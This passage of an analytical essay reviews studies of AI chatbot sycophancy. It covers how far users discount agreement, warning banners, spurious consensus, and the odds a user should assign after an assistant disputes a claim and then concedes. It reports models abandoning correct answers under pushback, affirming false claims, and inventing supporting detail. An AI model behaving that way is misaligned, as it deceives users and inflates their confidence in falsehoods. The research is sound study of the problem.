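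The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" could make the danger to informed users sound larger than it is. An informed user's assumptions about the assistant are correct, so on average she is right at least 99% of the time when she reaches 99% certainty. If she starts at 50%, she can therefore become that sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all rates of sycophancy. The large numbers in the table depend on users who don't discount the assistant's agreement. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

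None of these results come from human participants. The result assumes that the naive user trusts the assistant, forgets nothing, has no other source, and receives an endless supply of new claims. If the user read one impartial fact elsewhere for every reply, the sycophantic share of the evidence would halve. At worst, that would move a naive user from the bottom row of the table to the one above.

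It is unclear which row best fits real assistants. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimated sycophancy rate of 50–70% for leading models, but only as a rough guide. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the default-style assistant's arguments favoured the user's side. Very roughly, an assistant in the model would match that figure with 25% sycophantic replies if it could invent claims, or 50% if it couldn't.

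### Agreement looks like fairness

Real users' opinions of agreeing assistants suggest that they are closer to the naive user than to the informed one. In the political experiments, Rathje and colleagues found that people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds on how to treat the user's view. A supporter and an opponent of gun control could each have thought their chatbot was fair even though the two chatbots argued opposite sides.

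This is partly reasonable, because someone who has good grounds for a view also has grounds to doubt a source that contradicts it. But judging bias this way makes it very hard to notice when an assistant agrees with everybody.

In the conflict experiments, participants often called the agreeing assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, such remarks were about as common for the assistant that condemned users. The praise was unwarranted in both cases, because the researchers had fixed each assistant's verdict before the user typed anything. In the live chats, people also rated the agreeing assistant 0.43 points higher for competence and 0.45 points higher for integrity, on scales from 0 to 7.

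But distrust doesn't necessarily lead people to discount a reply. In the label experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the 801 participants rated the supposed AI about a point lower for integrity than the supposed human, yet its validation swayed them about as much.

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants gave highly sycophantic chatbots much higher sycophancy ratings than less sycophantic ones (*d* = 2.32). In conversations about moral questions, the average scores for uncritical agreement were 4.36 for the highly sycophantic chatbots and 2.39 for the others. But these participants knew from the questionnaire what to look for. Students in Bo and colleagues' debugging task had no such cue, and half of them noticed no difference between the two chatbots.

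Even people who notice that a chatbot is sycophantic may not discount its agreement. In studies that Chandra and colleagues review, one user said that you tend not to take a "yes man" seriously, while another thought the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". They also describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Torres eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusion continued. His case alone can't show how common this is.

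Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment tests this without relying on what people say about the assistant. If participants had fully allowed for the one-sided selection, they shouldn't, on average, have become surer of their original leaning, but with the more sycophantic assistant they did. The researchers conclude from participants' choices that users aren't "immune" to sycophancy. However, nobody had told participants that the assistant had instructions to support them.

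### A warning above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, did tell people. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with the same agreeing assistant as in the earlier live chats. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the chat page:

- no banner
- a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, not human
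- a banner stating that it was AI and might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The banner stayed on the screen throughout the eight-round chat. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they thought they had been, and how willing they were to make amends.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. These are the effects of the two warnings compared with no banner, in standard deviations:

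| Rating | Warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| The chatbot's objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| "I was in the right" | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make repairs | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the AI but do not reliably reduce its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

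The evidence that the warnings reduced perceived objectivity more than feeling "in the right" is weaker than the title suggests. The drop in feeling in the right was nearly as large as the drop in perceived objectivity, though only the latter was significant. The researchers had also planned to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out a benefit of 0.15 SD. For feeling in the right, the margins of error allowed benefits of up to 0.19 SD for one warning and 0.20 SD for the other. Pooling the two warnings gives a drop of about 0.085 SD, just short of significance.

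Even if the drop is real, one of that size would be small. If ratings varied as much as in the earlier live chats, it would be about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale. The gap between the agreeing and critical assistants in those chats was 1.03 points. The warnings may have helped a little, but they can't have removed most of the effect of agreement unless agreement accounted for only a small part of that gap.

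By comparison, a user who had assumed that the assistant agrees with 10% of wrong users should, in theory, drop from 93% sure to 70% after a warning that the true figure is 60%. The banner gave no figure, and "may agree" fits almost any rate, so people who already suspected flattery would have learned nothing from it. A banner with an actual rate would better test whether people can discount such agreement.

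Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other reasons. The warnings didn't reduce how understood and cared for people felt, and sycophancy may influence people through those feelings. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. They cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery continued to influence people who had recognised it as insincere. They also report that Marvel and Ju (2026) found no reduction in overconfidence from warnings about sycophancy in political chats.

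Disclosure does work in some settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which studied 1,500 people's views on policies, found that telling users a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Perhaps this is because resisting persuasion lets people keep the opinion they came with. Discounting agreement is presumably less welcome, because it means giving up some confidence in that opinion.

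### Advice chosen to agree

People failed to discount this kind of agreement long before chatbots existed. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked people to estimate the calories in various foods, then let them revise their answers after seeing other people's estimates. Some of those estimates were drawn at random from a pool, and the rest were chosen to be close to the participant's first answer.

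Suppose a dish has 300 calories and someone guesses 200. Three random advisers might say 250, 340 and 420. Averaging all four numbers gives about 303, which is almost exactly right, but the advisers disagree so much that the person may not feel sure of the result. Advisers chosen because their guesses are close to the person's own might say 190, 205 and 210. The average is then about 201, which is about 100 calories too low, but everyone seems to agree.

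Participants were more confident but less accurate after the selected advice. Yaniv and colleagues conclude that people pay attention to how well opinions agree and neglect how those opinions were sampled.

An assistant that presents only facts in the user's favour does something similar, so this result applies fairly well to it. The result applies less well to an assistant that just says "yes", because a single source can't create the impression that several people agree. As in many of the AI experiments, part of the difference in confidence may also come from disagreement, in this case among the random advisers.

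### The same report counted twice

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied how people use reports that share a source. Participants estimated an unknown number and earned more for accurate estimates. In one version, they saw separate estimates from four computers. In the other, they saw the first computer's estimate and three reports that each averaged it with one of the other estimates.

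Say the four computers estimate 1,000, 200, 200 and 200, which average 400. In the second version, participants see 1,000, 600, 600 and 600. Someone who averages those gets 700, because they have counted the first computer's estimate several times. Participants can still work out the correct answer, because if 600 is the average of 1,000 and another number, that number must be 200.

Many participants treated the overlapping reports as separate, so their answers leaned too far towards the shared estimate. Others corrected for the overlap almost fully. Most participants had the arithmetic skills to do so. Enke and Zimmermann attribute the errors mainly to people not noticing or thinking through the overlap when the problem was moderately complex.

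A user who asks an assistant the same question three times faces a version of this problem. With the rates from the first example, one "yes" justifies raising the user's confidence from 60% to 70%. If the user treated three as independent, their confidence would rise to 79% after the second and 86% after the third. But if the assistant would have repeated its first answer whether or not it was true, the second and third add no evidence, and the user should stay at 70%.

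Enke and Zimmermann's experiment was about numbers, and participants had a full description of how the reports overlapped. Chatbot users get no such description, and the assistant's reply may overlap with their own opinion as well as with its earlier replies. Users may therefore do worse than the participants, although nobody in the experiment had a belief to protect.

People gave considerably better answers when Enke and Zimmermann directed their attention to the separate estimates behind the reports. The cook could do something similar by opening a new chat and saying that searing does *not* seal in the juices. If the assistant agrees with that just as readily, its first "yes" had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and he should go back to being 60% sure.

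## When the assistant first disagrees and then gives in

Suppose instead that the chatbot first tells the steak cook that searing browns the surface but doesn't keep the juice in. He replies that he's pretty sure it does. The chatbot then apologises, tells him he is right and says that a hot pan locks the moisture inside.

This reversal may impress him more than agreement from the start would have. Because the chatbot first disagreed, it doesn't look like a flatterer, and its apology suggests that it rechecked the question and found a mistake. It seems to have judged the question twice and agreed with him the second time, after more careful thought.

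If a chatbot corrects a user's false belief about steak, then gives in when he objects without adding any information about steak, its concession is not a second opinion. His objection caused the concession, and the chatbot would have stood by its correction if he had typed "thanks" instead.

A study of conversational "nudges" shows that a model's concession may have little to do with rethinking. One of its researchers explains in Stuff (2026) that the models first produced true and false statements about a film or book, then judged those statements in a separate interaction. When the researchers pressed them, the models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, some models also surrounded an invented film scene with accurate historical details. A model that gives in can therefore also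 make up convincing support for the false claim.

### What the two replies are worth

A concession can be some evidence that the user's claim is true, because an assistant may give in more readily to users who are right. For example, a hypothetical assistant might dispute 10% of users' true claims and 80% of their false ones. When users object, it might give in to 90% of those who are right and 70% of those who are wrong.

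A user who starts out 60% sure has odds of 1.5. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of each reply gives:

After the dispute: 1.5 × 10/80 = 0.1875, or about 16%

After the concession: 0.1875 × 90/70 = 0.241, or about 19%

The dispute should lower the user's confidence from 60% to 16%, and the concession should raise it only to 19%. Suppose there are 1,000 such users, 600 of whom are right. The assistant disputes 60 of the true claims and 320 of the false ones, so 16% of the users it disagrees with are right. It then gives in on 54 of those true claims and 224 of the false ones, so 19% of the users who receive a concession are right.

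Suppose the user forgets the dispute and treats the concession as immediate agreement. This assistant immediately agrees with 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so immediate agreement is 4.5 times as likely if the user is right as if they are wrong. The odds become 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75, which makes the user about 87% sure. If all 278 people reasoned this way, they would be overconfident by an average of 68 percentage points.

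That user makes two separate mistakes, and someone could make either without the other:

| | Concession taken at its true worth | Concession taken as fresh agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute counted | 19% | 46% |
| Dispute forgotten | 66% | 87% |

Forgetting that the assistant first disagreed does more harm than mistaking its concession for a second, independent opinion. Someone who remembers the disagreement but makes the second mistake ends up 46% confident in the belief, still less sure than before the chat.

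### How often models give in

How often an assistant gives in varies widely from test to test. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly dispute an assistant's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The default assistant finished with 59.6% of its answers right, compared with 81.9% for the one told to put accuracy first, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the instructions seem to have changed how the model handled objections rather than its knowledge.

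The paper doesn't report how many answers were right before the challenges began, so these figures aren't rates of giving in. Most changes came early. In the first two turns counted, the strongly sycophantic assistant changed its answer on 2,728 of the 3,160 questions, and the accuracy-first assistant changed its answer on 923. The accuracy-first assistant was wrong on only about 570 questions at the end, so at least 350 of its changed answers must have ended up right, either because it changed back or because it corrected an error.

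In a separate test where their initial answers were questioned, the same four assistants wrongly changed between 4.2% and 15.4% of their answers. Even the assistant instructed to back down whenever a user objected usually kept its answer.

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, November 2026) reports much lower figures. It describes a study published in *Scientific Reports*, in which Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues wrote 100 false statements and repeated each one 50 times to seven models. The share of replies affirming the false statement ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5.

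Those percentages count replies rather than claims, so they don't show how much a model shifts during a conversation. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements when it first saw them and 18 at the fiftieth repetition, so it must have accepted at least 15 of the 97 statements it had first rejected, or about 15%. Claude's 0.08% is four replies out of 5,000.

The claims, such as "Cheese is green", were also easier to reject than TruthfulQA's misconceptions. Repeating a claim gives a model little reason to change its answer, whereas a user who argues for another answer may offer a reason that sounds plausible. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), the user kept making misleading arguments about difficult exam questions.

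Three of these studies included GPT-4o, so their tests can be compared on the same model, although the exact versions may differ. The third, *Performance of the Large Language Models*, tested models on 237 questions from the Chinese nurse licensing exam and challenged their answers up to three times.

| What GPT-4o faced | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple false claims, each repeated 50 times | Affirmed them in under 1.5% of replies |
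| Three rounds of challenges to its nursing exam answers | Gave up about 25% of its right answers |
| Sustained misleading arguments about hard exam questions | Finished with 27.32% of answers right |

The low score in the last row may be partly due to questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer in the first place. Still, no single number can describe how often even one model gives in.

All of these models except GPT-5.4-mini are old by now, but assistants still give in. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to correct climate answers from 15 models. Every model abandoned many of its correct answers, usually at the first objection. The report doesn't give results by model, so Illingworth tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave in.

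### Does giving in track the truth?

How much a concession is worth depends on whether the assistant gives in more often to people who are right. The nursing study offers a rough estimate, because it counts changes in both directions. Its figures imply the following for the four models:

| Model | Right answers it gave up | Wrong answers it put right | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
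| GPT-4o | 41 of 166 (25%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 1.0 |
| Sider Fusion | 27 of 142 (19%) | 25 of 95 (26%) | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 43 of 205 (21%) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 of 192 (20%) | 17 of 45 (38%) | 1.9 |

The last column is only approximately the likelihood ratio of a concession, because a model could also have replaced one wrong answer with another. The invented assistant's ratio of 90/70, or about 1.3, falls within the column's range. GPT-4o's changes of answer carried almost no information about who was right. Even a change by DeepSeek would raise the probability that the user is right from 16% to only about 26%.

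If models conceded less often, their concessions would not necessarily be more informative, because the models might also reject valid corrections. Tan and colleagues trained a small model to resist misleading arguments and accept sound ones. On safety questions, its accuracy under misleading arguments rose from 4.21% to 76.54%.

Users can also choose when to stop. Some models in Rodriguez and colleagues' study alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, warns in the University of Arizona's announcement that a decision could then depend on "the phase of the oscillation". In practice, the result may be worse than if users stopped at random, because people are more likely to stop arguing once the assistant agrees with them. If an assistant gave in to one objection in ten at random, someone who objected up to ten times would get at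 least one concession 65% of the time.

The researchers showed each model its false statements again in new conversations, and most of the models corrected them. GPT-4o and three others did so every time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four. This is good evidence that many of the errors came from the earlier conversation rather than from a settled view of the facts.

### Does a concession persuade people or put them off?

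The assistant's concession may persuade the user because it looks like a considered change of mind, in which case the user's confidence could end up near 87%. Or it may discredit the assistant, because the user may conclude that an assistant that drops its answer at the first objection didn't know much to begin with.

The second outcome gives the user little protection. A user who responds to the concession by ignoring the assistant altogether also discards the earlier dispute, which was the informative reply. Their confidence returns to 60%, which is 41 points too high given the rates above.

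Some evidence suggests that people admire an admission of error. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people chatted with a sociable chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a webpage, an "expert" chatbot or Drew itself corrected the claim. All three corrections worked about equally well, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the webpage's. One participant thought that Drew's willingness to check its statements "makes him appear more honest".

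Drew's corrections were true and unprompted, so they were nearly the opposite of a sycophantic concession. But the cook can't tell that the chatbot's concession is false. He believes that searing seals in the juices, so the chatbot's apology looks to him like an honest correction. If he thought about it, he could notice that he prompted it. Sen and Lee measured trust only at the end, so their results don't show whether Drew gained trust by correcting itself or lost trust when someone else corrected it.

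People seem to become surer of their views when human opponents start agreeing with them. In *On Being Influenced While Trying to Persuade* (Prislin, Boyle and colleagues, 2011), 155 students played political candidates and argued for their positions on ten issues in front of three "voters", who all worked for the researchers. For some candidates, all three voters disagreed on the first five issues, then two of them switched to agreeing on the last five. The researchers judged the candidates' certainty by counting signs of unease in videos, such as fidgeting and stumbling over words.

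| How the voters behaved | Certainty, fifth issue | Certainty, last issue |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreed throughout | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Disagreed, then most agreed | −0.14 | 0.37 |
| Most agreed, then all disagreed | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| Disagreed throughout | −0.09 | −0.54 |

These are standardised scores, so zero is roughly average. Candidates who won over a hostile audience finished nearly as certain as those who had support all along, which resembles the case of the user who forgets the dispute. But the voters began to agree about new issues without taking back their earlier disagreement, and fidgeting is an indirect measure of how sure someone is about a particular claim.

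The closest study of chatbots is Sun and Wang's experiment, in which assistants discussed self-driving cars with users. Every assistant opened with a balanced overview, and some then took the user's side. People found this shift less authentic than continued balance when the assistant also praised them (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale), but more authentic when its tone was neutral (4.09 against 3.71). Lower perceived authenticity went with lower trust. An effusive apology might therefore make a concession less convincing than it would be in a neutral tone.

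Sun and Wang considered that people might see a change of position as calculated manipulation, but adapting to the user made no overall difference to how authentic the assistants seemed. People may not have paid much attention to the adapting. They rated the adapting assistants 4.58 for seeming to adjust to their views and the balanced ones 4.01, which is not a large gap for assistants with opposite instructions. None of these assistants started by telling the user they were wrong, so the study did not test what happens when an assistant disagrees and then gives in.

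In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants used a chatbot that was supposed to oppose them but sometimes changed its opinions. Only two participants (7%) complained about the inconsistency, and both thought it made the chatbot less reliable. Others may have noticed without mentioning it.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people were more likely to move away from the AI's position when it sounded unsure. A hesitant "you may well be right" could therefore raise the cook's confidence less than a firm "you're right". Jones and colleagues' results suggest that giving in would not discredit the assistant much, because an assistant that had been wrong four times was just as persuasive as before unless people saw the correct answers. However, those errors went unnoticed, while an assistant that gives in says it was wrong.

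Whether the assistant's initial disagreement lowers people's confidence matters at least as much. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people using an AI to work out a diagnosis, confidence rose after the AI confirmed their choice but barely fell after it contradicted them. Some people became moderately less confident, while others switched to the AI's answer and were about as sure of it as they had been of their own. If most people who object lose little confidence, they start in the bottom row of the earlier table, where they end up at 66% even if they interpret the concession correctly. Contradiction had a much stronger effect in the number game, perhaps because a set of numbers, unlike a chatbot's opinion, can prove a guess wrong.

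On this evidence, a calm, confident concession probably persuades more people than it puts off, but one full of apology and praise may not. This is a guess based on related results, because nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures people's confidence in a false belief after they see an assistant give in.

### The missing experiment

Participants would answer a factual question, rate their confidence and tell an assistant their answer. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of five groups:

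| Group | First reply | Reply after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The user is right | No objection needed |
| Firm | The user is wrong | The user is still wrong |
| Plain concession | The user is wrong | The user is right |
| Apologetic concession | The user is wrong | The user is right, with an apology and praise |
| Second assistant | The user is wrong | A new assistant, which hasn't seen the dispute, tells the user they are right |

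Everyone in the last four groups would send the same ready-made objection, such as "I don't think that's correct". If people could choose whether to object, the most stubborn would object and the rest would drop their belief, so neither set of people could be compared fairly with the agreement group. The assistant's replies would give a verdict but no new facts.

Comparing the plain concession with the second assistant's agreement would test most directly whether people see what caused the concession. The two would be worded the same, but the user's objection would not have prompted the second assistant's agreement. If both groups ended up equally sure, people would be treating a concession as an independent opinion. If the plain concession raised confidence less, they would be discounting it at least partly. The apologetic group would show whether it matters how the assistant gives in, and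 Frantzi and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it does.

To find out whether the assistant's disagreement affected participants, the researchers could ask them to rate their confidence after the assistant disagrees and before it gives in. They should ask only half of the participants, since the rating might remind people of a dispute they would otherwise have forgotten. Later, the assistant could give everyone advice on an unrelated question. If giving in made people trust the assistant less, the concession groups would follow this advice less often than the firm group.

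The main comparison would cover people whose first answer was wrong. If they make up 40% of participants, detecting a difference of 0.3 SD between two groups would require roughly 440 people per group, or 2,200 in total. The researchers could also ask the question again a week later, before revealing the correct answer, to test whether people remember that the assistant agreed with them but forget that it first told them they were wrong.
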